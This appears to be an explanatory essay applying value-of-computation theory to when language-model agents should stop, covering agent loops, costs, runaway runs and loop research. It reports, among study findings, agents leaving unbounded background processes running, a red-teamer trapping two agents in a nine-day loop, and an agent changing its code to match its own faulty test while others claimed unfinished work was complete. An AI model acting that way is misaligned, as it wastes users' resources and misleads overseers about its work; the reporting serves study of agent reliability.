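# When an agent should stop thinking: value-of-computation theory and stopping rules for language-model agents

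## What does an agent have to decide when it decides to stop?

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model reads a task, reasons about it, calls a tool such as a web search or a command line, reads the result and chooses what to do next. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the most familiar kind. An agent may work for a minute or for several days, and it may start other agents to help. Each step costs money and takes time, and usually nobody knows beforehand how many steps a task needs.

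Decision theorists took up a general form of this problem in the 1960s. Their line of work, rational metareasoning, treats thinking as something an agent chooses to do. Its central quantity is the value of computation, which is how much a further step of thinking is expected to improve the eventual decision, minus the value of the time and other resources that step uses. The agent should keep thinking while this value is positive, then act. How well this rule fits a language-model agent depends on how the agent runs.

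### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's agent. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

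Anthropic gives a worked example in its developer documentation. A user asks Claude to fix the failing tests for one file. On the first pass, Claude runs the tests and gets three failures. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and they pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in a sentence and calls no tool, so the loop ends.

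The program checks only whether the latest reply contains a tool call, not whether the job is finished. The model could have reported success after the first pass, or continued after the third to test things nobody had asked about. Passing tests give it a natural place to stop, but a request like "improve this codebase" does not, and Anthropic warns that runs on such open-ended prompts can go on for a long time.

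A run can also end when it reaches a hard limit that a developer has set on turns, money or time. These limits apply whether or not the task is finished. In Anthropic's example, a limit of two turns would have stopped the run after the model had read the files but before it had edited anything, so the user would have paid for the reading and got no repair. A run can go slightly over a spending cap, because Claude Code can calculate the price of a reply only after the reply has arrived.

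### Why later steps cost more

Providers count and price model use in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time. In the loop, the context keeps growing because each new call includes the whole history of earlier reasoning, file contents, and error messages. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model has processed about 5 million tokens in total after 100 steps and about 20 million after 200, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total.

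Caching reduces this cost, because the provider stores the results of processing text the model has already read and charges much less for reading it again. Bolin explains that when caching works, computation grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. The bill still grows faster than the conversation's length, since the provider charges the reduced rate for every stored token at every step.

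*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. At the median, a step reread about 119,000 tokens of history, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. Rereading accounted for 59.5% of the total cost at list prices, and writing for 11.2%. The median session cost 61 cents, but the mean was $9.70 and the most expensive 1% cost at least $178 each, so a few very long sessions account for much of the spending.

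At current prices, a step costs noticeably more as the history behind it grows. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and 20 cents per million tokens read from the cache. Excluding any charge for storing text, a step with those median token counts would cost about 4 cents. The same step with 500,000 tokens of history would cost about 12 cents. If the cache has expired, as often happens while a user is away, rereading 119,000 tokens at the full input rate costs 95 cents.

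Both companies' agents also compact the context when it nears its maximum size, replacing older history with a summary. Each step then takes less compute again, but the summary can lose detail. An agent that has lost the record of a failed attempt may well repeat it.

### Choosing what to do, and choosing whether to think

The standard account of rational choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces it with a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. Utility is a number for how good the chooser considers an outcome. Suppose the walker rates a dry walk without the umbrella at 10, a walk with it at 7 in any weather, and a soaking at 0. If the chance of rain is 40%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Taking it has an expected utility of 7, so the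 walker should take it.

That 40% is the walker's prior belief, held before looking anything up. Suppose the walker then checks a forecast that is right four times in five, in both wet and dry weather. A forecast of rain raises the probability of rain to about 73%, and a forecast of dry weather lowers it to about 14%. The revised probability is the posterior belief. At 14%, leaving the umbrella behind scores 8.6 and beats taking it, so the forecast can change what the walker does. In a monsoon, with a prior of 95%, a dry forecast lowers the probability of rain only to 83%, and the walker takes the umbrella whatever the forecast.

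An agent makes an object-level decision when it chooses what to do in the world, such as whether to take the umbrella, and a metalevel decision when it chooses what thinking or inquiry to do, such as whether to check the forecast. The right metalevel decision depends on the object-level choice the agent faces. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driver who has to react to a sudden obstacle with hardly any thought, while someone choosing a retirement investment should deliberate slowly.

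Stopping is a decision at the metalevel, where an agent chooses what to compute. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes this as a choice among every available computation and one special action, which ends deliberation and acts on the current belief. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) point out in *Selecting Computations* that bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs, do not include stopping as an option because their designers intended them for endless sequences of trials.

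The agent loop resembles this menu. A tool call corresponds to a computation, and the final message to the action that ends deliberation. But the match is imperfect. In the theory, computations have no effects outside the agent, whereas a tool call may send an email or delete a database. Running a test or reading a file counts as a computation because it only informs a decision, but deploying the code does not count. Hay and colleagues also assign the same fixed penalty to every computation, which they acknowledge is a simplification, but an agent's steps take more compute as its context fills. And an ordinary agent has no separate component that weighs the options on the menu, so the model that does the work chooses, in the same stream of text, whether to do more of it.

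### Three decisions

"When should the agent stop?" covers three decisions that draw on different information.

One decision is whether to stop a run already under way. It comes up at every checkpoint, meaning any point where a stopping rule is applied. By then the agent has evidence from the run, such as which tests passed, which searches found nothing, and how much the last few steps achieved. It can stop by submitting an answer, asking the user a question, or giving up.

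A budget set in advance can't use that evidence. Someone picks a number of tokens or dollars based on how the task looks, which is a poor guide. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software-repair tasks, four times each. For the same model and task, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases used 30 times the tokens. They also had each model inspect the code and predict its own consumption before starting. The predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best, and every model guessed too low. Bai and colleagues still think such forecasts could flag the tasks likely to be expensive, which seems fair, but budgets based directly on them would cut off a good deal of useful work.

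The remaining decision is whether to start another subagent, an agent that does part of the task for the agent that started it (the orchestrator). Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary, which keeps the orchestrator's context short and its later steps cheaper. But the subagent's own reading and reasoning add to the bill. In Claude Code, the model chooses when to delegate by comparing the task with a written description of each subagent. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex in May 2026 started subagents only when the user asked.

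Delegating is a bigger commitment than taking one more step, because the orchestrator starts a whole run without knowing how long it will be. If it starts ten subagents at once, it also can't use what the first one finds to judge whether the other nine are worth starting.

### Four ways of running on

A runaway run is one that continues after further work is no longer worth the resources it uses. Such runs are common enough in practice that researchers have studied them, and they go wrong in more than one way.

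Some agent loops have no effective limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this failure as a feedback path that can keep triggering costly actions, or keep enlarging the agent's stored history, without an effective bound. Its leading example is the open-source project bisheng, whose code calls the model again whenever the model's reply requests another tool, adds each web search to the history, and caps neither the number of calls nor the time. The loop ends if the model stops requesting tools, but Hou and colleagues don't count this as a bound because it depends on the model's output. By their standard, the plain agent loop is also unbounded until somebody adds a hard limit. Engineers can fix this by capping the whole path, including retries and handoffs, without estimating what the next step is worth.

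An agent can repeat itself without making progress even when its program has proper limits. Hou and colleagues leave most of this repetition out of their study because it can be detected only in the record of a run, not in the source code. Bai and colleagues found that when the same model attempted the same task several times, the expensive attempts viewed and edited the same files over and over. Most models also cost more to run on tasks that every model failed than on tasks that every model solved. Bai and colleagues suspect that models have no reliable way to recognise a task they can't do. A hard limit ends such a run only after the agent has used everything the limit allows. Ending it sooner requires some measure of progress. A stuck agent may also need a push towards a different approach, since the task is not always impossible.

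An agent may keep verifying its answer after it has solved the problem. In a summary of earlier studies of coding agents, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) lists work after a passing solution as one source of extra token use, along with repeated file views and retry loops. Each check may be new and may even yield new information, so a detector that looks for repeated actions can miss this. The agent needs to test whether any likely result would change the answer it is about to give. That test is not trivial to apply, since some late checks do catch real errors.

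Subagents can also multiply. Anthropic's early research agents would start 50 subagents for a simple query, according to a company account quoted by Simon Willison, and Anthropic now reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand. If every agent may start five others, three levels of delegation produce 155 subagents, even if each one stops promptly when its own piece is done. For this reason, OpenAI by default doesn't let Codex's subagents start their own, and warns that deeper nesting can lead to "repeated fan-out". Codex also has a cap of six simultaneous threads, but this limits only how many agents are open at once, not the total. A remedy has to cover the whole tree of agents, as Anthropic's spending cap does by counting what subagents spend.

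In theory, a rule derived from the value of computation should handle all four cases, because in each one the agent takes a step that isn't worth the time and compute it uses. Checking a settled answer looks like the easiest case, since in the theory information that cannot change a decision has no value. Repetition is harder because the rule relies on the agent's own estimate of what the next attempt will achieve, and an agent that wrongly expects every retry to succeed will judge every retry worthwhile. With subagents, an agent that applies the rule to each one separately may launch fifty that largely duplicate one another. In a program like bisheng's, no stopping rule can help until a developer writes the code that applies it.

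## How do agents come to run on without end, and how often?

Programs like bisheng's, which keep calling a model with no limit on the number of calls, make up a small share of public agent software. Hou and colleagues looked for them with static analysis, which examines source code without running it. They gathered 6,549 public repositories of Python agents built with eight popular frameworks (libraries that supply the agent loop and its settings), leaving out tutorials and isolated examples. Their tool traced each path by which a program could return to the same model call, tool call or handoff, and checked whether any limit would stop the repetition. It found 340 candidates. A language model filtered out those that looked harmless, leaving 74, and two of the researchers read the code behind each one. They confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects.

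### What counts as a bound

One of the confirmed loops is in a virtual assistant that the chip maker NVIDIA publishes. The program sends the conversation to the model, and if the reply contains text or a tool call, the program passes it on and the loop ends. If the reply is empty, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and sends everything again. One reminder is presumably enough most of the time. But if something in the conversation makes the model return an empty reply every time, the program keeps resending the conversation, slightly longer on each attempt, because it has no retry cap or timeout.

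Any usable reply ends this loop, but that exit depends on the model, as bisheng's does, so it doesn't count as a bound. A retry counter, a timeout or a token budget would count, because each ends the loop whatever the model does. This strict rule makes sense because whatever caused the first failure may well cause the next. In another confirmed case, the LiteRAG project, the program asks the model for a plan until it gets one it can parse, and discards the parsing error each time. A model that can't produce the right format on the first attempt is unlikely to do better on later ones.

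A limit also has to constrain the path that repeats. Suppose one agent writes a report and an evaluator sends it back until it is good enough. A cap of ten turns on the writing agent ends each draft, but the evaluator can keep asking for new ones, so a hundred drafts could take up to a thousand turns without breaking the cap. All 68 confirmed loops lacked a limit on the path that repeated. The most common patterns were retries after an error (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no cap on turns (14). In all six of the tool's false alarms, the loop did have a limit, but it was somewhere hard to see, such as a framework's default setting.

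The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the sample, but this figure can't be used as the rate of runaway runs. Static analysis can show that a loop might continue, but not that it ever has. NVIDIA's assistant, for example, may have received a usable reply every time anyone ran it. The count also misses some loops. Hou and colleagues found seven more when they checked the alerts of two simpler detectors, and they didn't cover other programming languages or frameworks. The largest omission is repetition within a limit. An agent that spends 480 of its 500 allowed turns rereading one file isn't counted.

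Developers do run into endless loops. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) classified 944 resolved problem reports and requests from 21 projects. Some described agents that never reached an end condition. In one, the tasks kept repeating and the component that should have combined their results never ran. Others described programs that carried on after the end condition had been met, for instance because one agent stopped but the rest of the program did not. Each type can account for at most 40 of the 944, since the two most common problems in running several agents together were failed handoffs (62) and steps executed in the wrong order (40).

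### Nine days of conversation

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One researcher tried four times to trap agents in an endless loop. The targets, Ash and Flux, both ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model.

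On the first attempt, the researcher asked Ash to check its files for recent changes and to keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, checked again at increasing intervals for about three minutes, and stopped.

The second request was designed so that checking would never produce a final answer. Ash was to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that file for staleness. Ash wrote two shell scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, started both in the background and reported that the setup was complete. Neither script had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash said they would waste resources and leave processes that would be hard to kill later. It left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

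Next, the researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and replied to them for about six minutes before ending the exchange.

The fourth attempt worked. The researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, and gave them an opening question about how agents coordinate. They were still exchanging messages at least nine days later, and had used about 60,000 tokens and designed a coordination protocol. Flux had also scheduled a recurring job, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash.

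The loop ran for nine days but used only 60,000 tokens, about half of what a coding agent rereads in a median step in the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected. A spending cap might not have caught it for months. The background scripts would be even harder to catch with a limit on turns or tokens, because a shell script uses neither once it is running.

Both agents were also following an instruction that had no end condition. Outside these tests, the agents rarely acted unprompted, even when their owners told them to. Shapira and colleagues got the idea for the experiment from a false alarm, in which an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and took one of them down, then learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The experiment therefore shows that such loops can happen with ordinary tools, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

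### How often runs go on too long

To measure how often agents run on, researchers must judge when further work stopped being worth it. They have used different cutoffs, so their percentages don't measure the same thing.

For coding tasks, one natural stopping point is when the agent first has a correct solution. *Termination Lag* (2026) located that point in runs by five models on three benchmarks, using two agent frameworks. Across its main settings, the median share of a solved run's steps that came after the first correct patch ranged from 35% to 60%. Agents spent most of these steps on verification and exploration, and some later edits broke a correct fix. Only 1% to 4% of solved runs continued until they hit the step or context limit.

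Those percentages overstate the waste, probably by a lot. The researchers know from the benchmark when the patch is correct, while the agent has to find out. A test that passed was still worth running if it had a fair chance of failing.

On longer projects, agents more often stop too soon than run on too long. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) had coding agents build on their own earlier work through a series of steps, and found that few of the failures came from running out of time. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent's final report described the work as complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. Such reports are weak evidence of success, since 57% of the steps that had one failed, compared with 65% of all steps. Making agents stop sooner would not prevent these failures and would probably cause more of them.

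Users complain more about agents that run on than about agents that stop early. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted user reports of failed delegation by type. Agents that kept running or sat idle without progress made up 15.4% (1,017 reports), agents that used more resources than the user expected 9.1%, and agents that stopped early 4.5%. One user described an agent that repeatedly tried to "stop itself" and stayed in the loop. The mismatch with the coding results may arise because users easily notice an agent that is still running after an hour, but can mistake one that stops early and reports success for one that succeeded. Complaints can't yield a failure rate, because people seldom post about runs that went well.

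Repeated steps are easier to count than wasted effort, but they are a poor measure of it. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems. One category covers repeating completed steps without progress, and another covers failing to recognise that the task is finished. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses MAST to diagnose agents that carry out investigations, reports 15.7% for the first, 12.4% for the second and 6.2% for stopping too early, presumably as shares of all the failures identified. But with Google's Gemini-3-Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of the successful runs and 59% of the failed ones. Repeating a step can be useful, as when a programmer reruns a test after every edit.

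Agents loop more often on longer tasks. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions from data, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looped in 22% of runs on tasks of one to three steps and in 70% of runs on tasks of eleven or more. The length of an ordinary run on the same task predicted fairly well whether a run would loop, while the agent's usual habits predicted it no better than chance. This suggests looking for causes in what makes a task hard as well as in the model.

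### Why models repeat themselves

The most detailed account of looping, *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers models reasoning without tools. Pipis and colleagues gave open-weight reasoning models problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, and took 20 answers per problem at each of several temperatures. The temperature controls how often the program picks a next token other than the one the model gives the highest probability. At temperature zero, it never does. They counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

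Pipis and colleagues found that all the reasoning models they tested looped at low temperature, and that smaller ones looped more. At temperature zero, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen looped in 76% of its answers and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, another small model, looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. Overall, it looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning traces it was trained on, looped in 4%. If the student had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly, it would loop no more than the teacher, so the researchers attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

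One proposed explanation is that a model can avoid a correct step because the step is hard to learn. Suppose that at some point in the training examples, the writer restates something earlier with probability *p* and takes the correct next step with probability 1 − *p*. Restating is easy to learn, but the model can't tell the correct step apart from other plausible ones. If there are *n* candidates, including the correct one, the best the model can do is give each a probability of (1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, each candidate gets 0.14, compared with 0.3 for restating. At temperature zero, the model picks the most likely option, so it restates, returns to the same choice, and restates again. With *p* = 0.3, three candidates are enough to cause this.

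Pipis and colleagues tested the idea by training a small model on a kind of maze in which five paths led away from a junction and one of them reached the goal. The training examples moved towards the goal 70% of the time and jumped back to the start 30% of the time. At temperature zero, the trained model went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in about 5% of attempts, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random. With shorter paths, which made the right turn easier to learn, the looping almost disappeared.

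Loops also appeared when no step was hard. In a second maze, the training examples chose among the five paths at random, so a perfect learner would give each a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and they tended to be off in the same direction each time it returned to the junction. At temperature zero it therefore kept going down the same dead ends and reached the goal in 44% of attempts, compared with about 99% at higher temperatures. Similarly, in a real trace, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake in a divisibility problem, ran into a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times.

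Once a loop has started, the repeated text reinforces it, so the longer the loop lasts, the harder it is for the model to leave it unaided. The model predicts what comes next from the text so far, and text that has repeated several times usually keeps repeating. Pipis and colleagues added endlessly looping examples, one in a thousand, to the training data for the first maze. These had no noticeable effect early in a run, but once the model had begun to loop, the probability that it would return to the start climbed towards 1.

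Raising the temperature breaks most of these loops, which is why providers recommend it, but it doesn't teach the model the right step. In a version of the first maze whose training examples also included wrong paths, the model's answers at temperature 1 were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. So an agent can stop repeating itself word for word and still take far too many steps.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to current agents. The real models in the study had at most 32 billion parameters and are now old, and Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that the mazes capture only part of what happens in a real reasoning trace. They also retrained the maze models after a reader found an error in the setup, though their main conclusions held. Still, the prediction that loops appear where the next step is hard fits both the GPT-5.5 results and Bai and colleagues' finding that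 most models spend more on tasks that no model can solve.

### Repeated actions and lost memories

Agents that use tools can get stuck in loops even though each action brings back new text, which gives them a way out that a model reasoning alone lacks. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same result, and tests Qwen3-8B, a small model, on simulated tasks. In 69.8% of tasks, the model proposed a call it had already made. When the program refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead, the figure was 71.3%, so blocking the calls avoided rerunning the tool but didn't make the model less likely to request it. Further training on cases in which the agent had eventually broken out of a loop on its own taught the model to prefer the action that had worked, and reduced the figure to 13.6%.

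Seeing its earlier calls didn't help *DeLoop*'s model, and recognising the problem doesn't always help either. In one run described by *Terminal-World* (2026), an agent correctly noted that its terminal was stuck waiting for the end of a block of text, and tried Ctrl+C. When that failed, it kept trying Ctrl+C.

Other repetition comes from forgetting. *Terminal-World* also describes agents that presented a solution as new when it was logically identical to one that had already failed, and continued until they ran out of time. Compacting the context makes this more likely. *Same Context, Different Agents* distinguishes two groups of agents. In one group, 81% of the repeated actions rechecked a result that was still in the agent's memory. In the other, only 14% did, and agents mostly repeated actions to recover information that compaction had removed.

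A rule based on the value of computation should reject rechecking a result that is still in view, because doing so will rarely change the decision. But fetching a lost result may be the right next step, given what the agent now has. The waste happened earlier, when the summary left the result out, and a rule applied to one step at a time can't detect that. Compaction also has a benefit, since it halved the tokens used on runs with very large prompts, though it lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

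### Reasoning instead of acting

An agent can also run on without repeating any action, by planning at length when it could check its environment. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) examined about 4,000 runs by 19 models on real software issues in *The Danger of Overthinking*. They use "overthinking" to mean relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be seeking outside feedback. Some agents wrote increasingly elaborate plans and barely carried them out. Some issued a series of dependent actions at once without waiting to see whether the first had worked. Others gave up, or declared the task done, based on a prediction they had not tested.

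Another model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, scored each run for overthinking from 0 to 10 without being told whether the run had succeeded. Its scores agreed well with those of four human experts, though the comparison covered only 20 runs. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, and models with higher scores solved fewer issues. The researchers then ran OpenAI's o1 twice on each task at its low reasoning setting and kept whichever run had the lower score. This solved 27.3% of the issues for $800, compared with 29.1% for $1,400 when o1 ran once per task at its high setting.

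That result makes the score useful for choosing between runs, but it doesn't show that overthinking causes failure. A difficult issue could easily cause both long plans and a wrong fix. The score also combines running on with giving up too early, so you can't tell from a high average which one is happening.

Overthinking in this sense doesn't mean using too many tokens either. The o1 model's overthinking score was slightly higher at its low reasoning setting (2.8) than at its high one (2.4). Letting o1 call tools in the structured format it was trained for made a bigger difference, cutting the score from 2.4 to 1.1 and raising the share of issues solved from 29.1% to 47.7%. Cuadron and colleagues point out that no amount of extra reasoning can make up for an incomplete picture of the environment. For example, an agent that doesn't know which version of a library is installed can find out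 by running one command, but not by thinking longer.

These models are now far less capable than the best ones, so the exact figures matter less than the trade-off between thinking and observing the environment, which current agents still face at every step.

### When nothing marks the end

Many runs go on because nobody has specified what counts as finished. Using the same model both times, Ash stopped after three minutes when asked to check until nothing had changed, but carried on for nine days when asked to keep replying. Of the 68 loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed, 26 left the model to decide when to stop, and 23 had no exit.

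Agents sometimes keep running after they have produced a final answer. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) calls any reasoning or tool call after that point a "termination miss". A program can find these misses fairly easily in the record of a run, at least when the task requires the answer in a fixed form. They are much harder to detect when the request was to "improve" something, because any version could be the final one.

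Agents that lack a stopping criterion often make one up. In *Multi-step SWE*, they typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. One agent, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, was building a mail server and had the official specification in its workspace. It wrote a test that put a command's arguments in the wrong order, then changed its code to match the test. An invented criterion can end a run too soon, or prolong it for no reason if the test is impossible to pass.

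An agent also needs a criterion for stopping when it can't finish a task. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studies coding agents that run into temporary and permanent obstacles. If a call to the version-control system fails once, the agent should retry, because the next attempt may work. If the programming environment is damaged and the agent can't repair it, the agent should save its useful changes, state what it couldn't verify and hand over to a person. Giving up before gathering enough evidence or attempting a recovery is "premature handoff". Continuing after the evidence shows that the agent needs outside help is "over-persistence".

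A third attempt at a failed command is sensible if the fault may clear, and pointless if the agent has already seen that it won't. Someone who designs the obstacle knows which is true, but the agent has to judge from what has happened so far how likely another attempt is to change anything.

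## What is a further step of thinking worth?

A further step of thinking is worth taking if it is likely enough to change what the agent does, and the change would matter enough, to justify the resources it uses. Decision theorists first formalized this for outside information, such as the forecast in the umbrella example. Following that forecast raises the walker's expected utility from 7 to 7.88, so checking it is worth 0.88, minus any utility lost by checking. Checking is worth nothing in the monsoon because no forecast would give the walker a reason to act differently.

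### From buying information to paying for thought

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, set out this way of valuing information in 1966 with the example of a company bidding for a contract. The amount the company should pay for a fact depends on how the fact would change its bid. Suppose the company's own costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between zero and $2 million. With no further information, its best bid is $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its own costs exactly would add only about $10,000, because the best bid would change modestly. Learning the lowest rival bid would double the expected profit, because the company could bid just below it, or stay out if that bid was too low to beat profitably.

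Two years later, James Matheson asked the same question about analysis. According to Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Matheson calculated the value of analysing Howard's bidding problem further. Hay and colleagues recount that the statistician I. J. Good reached the idea independently in 1968, while thinking about how a chess program should choose which lines of play to examine. Good also distinguished two standards of rationality. An agent is Type I rational if its choices obey the axioms of decision theory, regardless of the time and effort its reasoning takes. It is Type II rational if it also takes that time and effort into account.

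Howard's idea is harder to apply to thinking than to forecasts, because a calculation only works out what the agent's information already implies, whereas a forecast adds a new fact. Standard decision theory assumes that the agent has already worked out every implication, so no calculation could be worth anything to such an agent.

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, avoid this problem by treating the agent as uncertain about its own future conclusions. An agent calculating the probability of some event doesn't know what figure it will reach, but it can have beliefs about that figure. If it has to act at once, it should use the average of the figures it might reach, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. It may also know from earlier problems how quickly such calculations converge, and so roughly where its belief could be after another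 ten seconds. Thinking for longer, like getting a forecast, has value because it may change the agent's belief enough to make a different action best.

Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program has to recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she is put on it unnecessarily, she may face a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from something like pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and goes untreated, her heart may stop. The utilities of these outcomes determine a threshold probability of respiratory failure, above which the program should recommend the ventilator.

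Calculating that probability exactly can take a long time, so the program computes an upper and a lower bound and gradually narrows the gap between them. In a typical run on a medical network of 37 variables, the gap halved about every 36 seconds on a computer of the time. Once both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, the program can make its recommendation without the exact probability. Horvitz and colleagues found that this could happen well before the calculation was complete.

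It can be right to stop even sooner, because the patient may be getting worse while the program computes. *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (Horvitz, 1990) describes Protos, a program that keeps computing only while the expected value of doing so is positive. In one case it made its recommendation after 20 seconds, while the threshold still lay between the bounds. In a less urgent version of the same case, it continued for 42 seconds, by which time the upper bound had dropped below the threshold.

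Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the theory for game-playing programs. Their 1989 paper, *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treats each step of a search as a decision and values it by its effect on the utility of the move finally chosen, rather than by a substitute score. Their Othello program soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs judged positions with the same evaluation function, so the advantage came from better choices about what to examine. Othello suits this approach unusually well, though, because the legal moves are known and the search steps are much alike, whereas a coding agent's next step could be almost anything.

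### The formula

Let *b* stand for what the agent currently believes and *c* for a computation it could perform. The value of computation is then:

VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[max over actions of expected utility after *c*] − max over actions of expected utility now − cost(*c*)

"Max over actions of expected utility now" is the value of acting immediately. To find it, the agent calculates the expected utility of each available action, given *b*, and takes the highest value.

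The part in square brackets is the same quantity after the computation. The agent doesn't know the result yet, so it considers each possible result and works out what it would then believe, which action would be best, and how good that action would be. E is the average of these values, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each result is. The last term, cost(*c*), covers everything the computation uses up.

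If at least one computation has a positive value, the agent performs the one with the highest. Otherwise it stops and acts.

The E is outside the "max" in the formula because the agent chooses its action after seeing the result. Some results would make the action that looks best now look better and others worse, but averaged over all of them, its expected utility would be the same as it is now. A computation can therefore add value only through results that would change the agent's choice. If none would, the first two terms cancel and only the cost remains, however much the agent learns.

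This strict standard is easy to apply too narrowly. A coding agent that reads a file may learn nothing that affects the current fix but something that helps with the next request. If there will be a next request, the agent's decisions on it belong in the calculation too. Evidence can also be part of what the user wants. Horvitz counted the clarity of an explanation among the things that give a medical program's advice its value. If a reviewer will accept a patch only with a second test report, submitting with two reports is a different action from submitting with one, and the agent can take it only after running the second test.

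It also follows that a computation's value is never negative before subtracting the time and compute it uses, because the agent can always disregard the result. That holds only if the agent interprets the result correctly. The agent in *Multi-step SWE* wrote a faulty test for its mail server and then changed its code to match, so it would have done better without the test.

This version of the formula values each computation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. *Learning to select computations* calls this the myopic value of computation. In the full definition, which that paper credits to Russell and Wefald, the agent may keep computing after *c* for as long as that is worthwhile, and the cost covers the whole sequence. The full definition is the correct one, but it is much harder to calculate. The myopic version can miss steps that are useful only in combination.

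### An illustration: testing a patch

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a coding agent believes its patch is correct with probability 0.7. Submitting the patch is worth +10 if it is correct and −10 if it is wrong, and abandoning it is worth 0. The agent can also run a test, which reduces the value of the outcome by 0.5. Correct patches pass the test 90% of the time, and wrong ones pass 20% of the time.

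Submitting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, which beats abandoning.

If the agent runs the test first, it passes with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The patch is then right with probability 0.63 / 0.69, or about 91%, and submitting it is worth about 8.26. The test fails with probability 0.31. The patch then has only about a 23% chance of being right, so submitting it would be worth −5.5 and the agent does better to abandon it for 0. The average is 0.69 × 8.26 + 0.31 × 0 = 5.7. Subtracting the 4 the agent could have had without the test, and the 0.5 for the test itself, gives the first test a value of +1.2.

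We can also get the 1.7 points, before subtracting the 0.5 for running the test, by counting the patches the test would stop. In 24% of cases the patch is wrong and the test catches it, which saves 10 points each time, or 2.4 on average. In 7% of cases the patch is right but fails the test, and the agent loses 10 points, or 0.7 on average. The gain therefore depends heavily on the quality of the test. If the test let through 60% of wrong patches instead of 20%, it would save only 1.2 points, and subtracting the 0.7 for good patches lost and the 0.5 for running it would leave a net gain of zero.

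Now suppose the first test has passed and the agent can run a second one with the same cost and error rates. The two tests' errors are independent. The table shows the agent's situation after each sequence of results.

| Results so far | Chance the patch is right | Value of submitting | Better action if the agent acts now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 4.0 | Submit |
| Pass | 91% | 8.3 | Submit |
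| Fail | 23% | −5.5 | Abandon |
| Pass, then pass | 98% | 9.6 | Submit |
| Pass, then fail | 57% | 1.4 | Submit |

If the second test failed, the agent's confidence in the patch would drop from 91% to 57%. The agent would still submit, because with these payoffs submitting is better whenever the patch is more likely right than wrong. Since neither result would change the decision, the test's one-step value is −0.5, and the agent should submit without running it.

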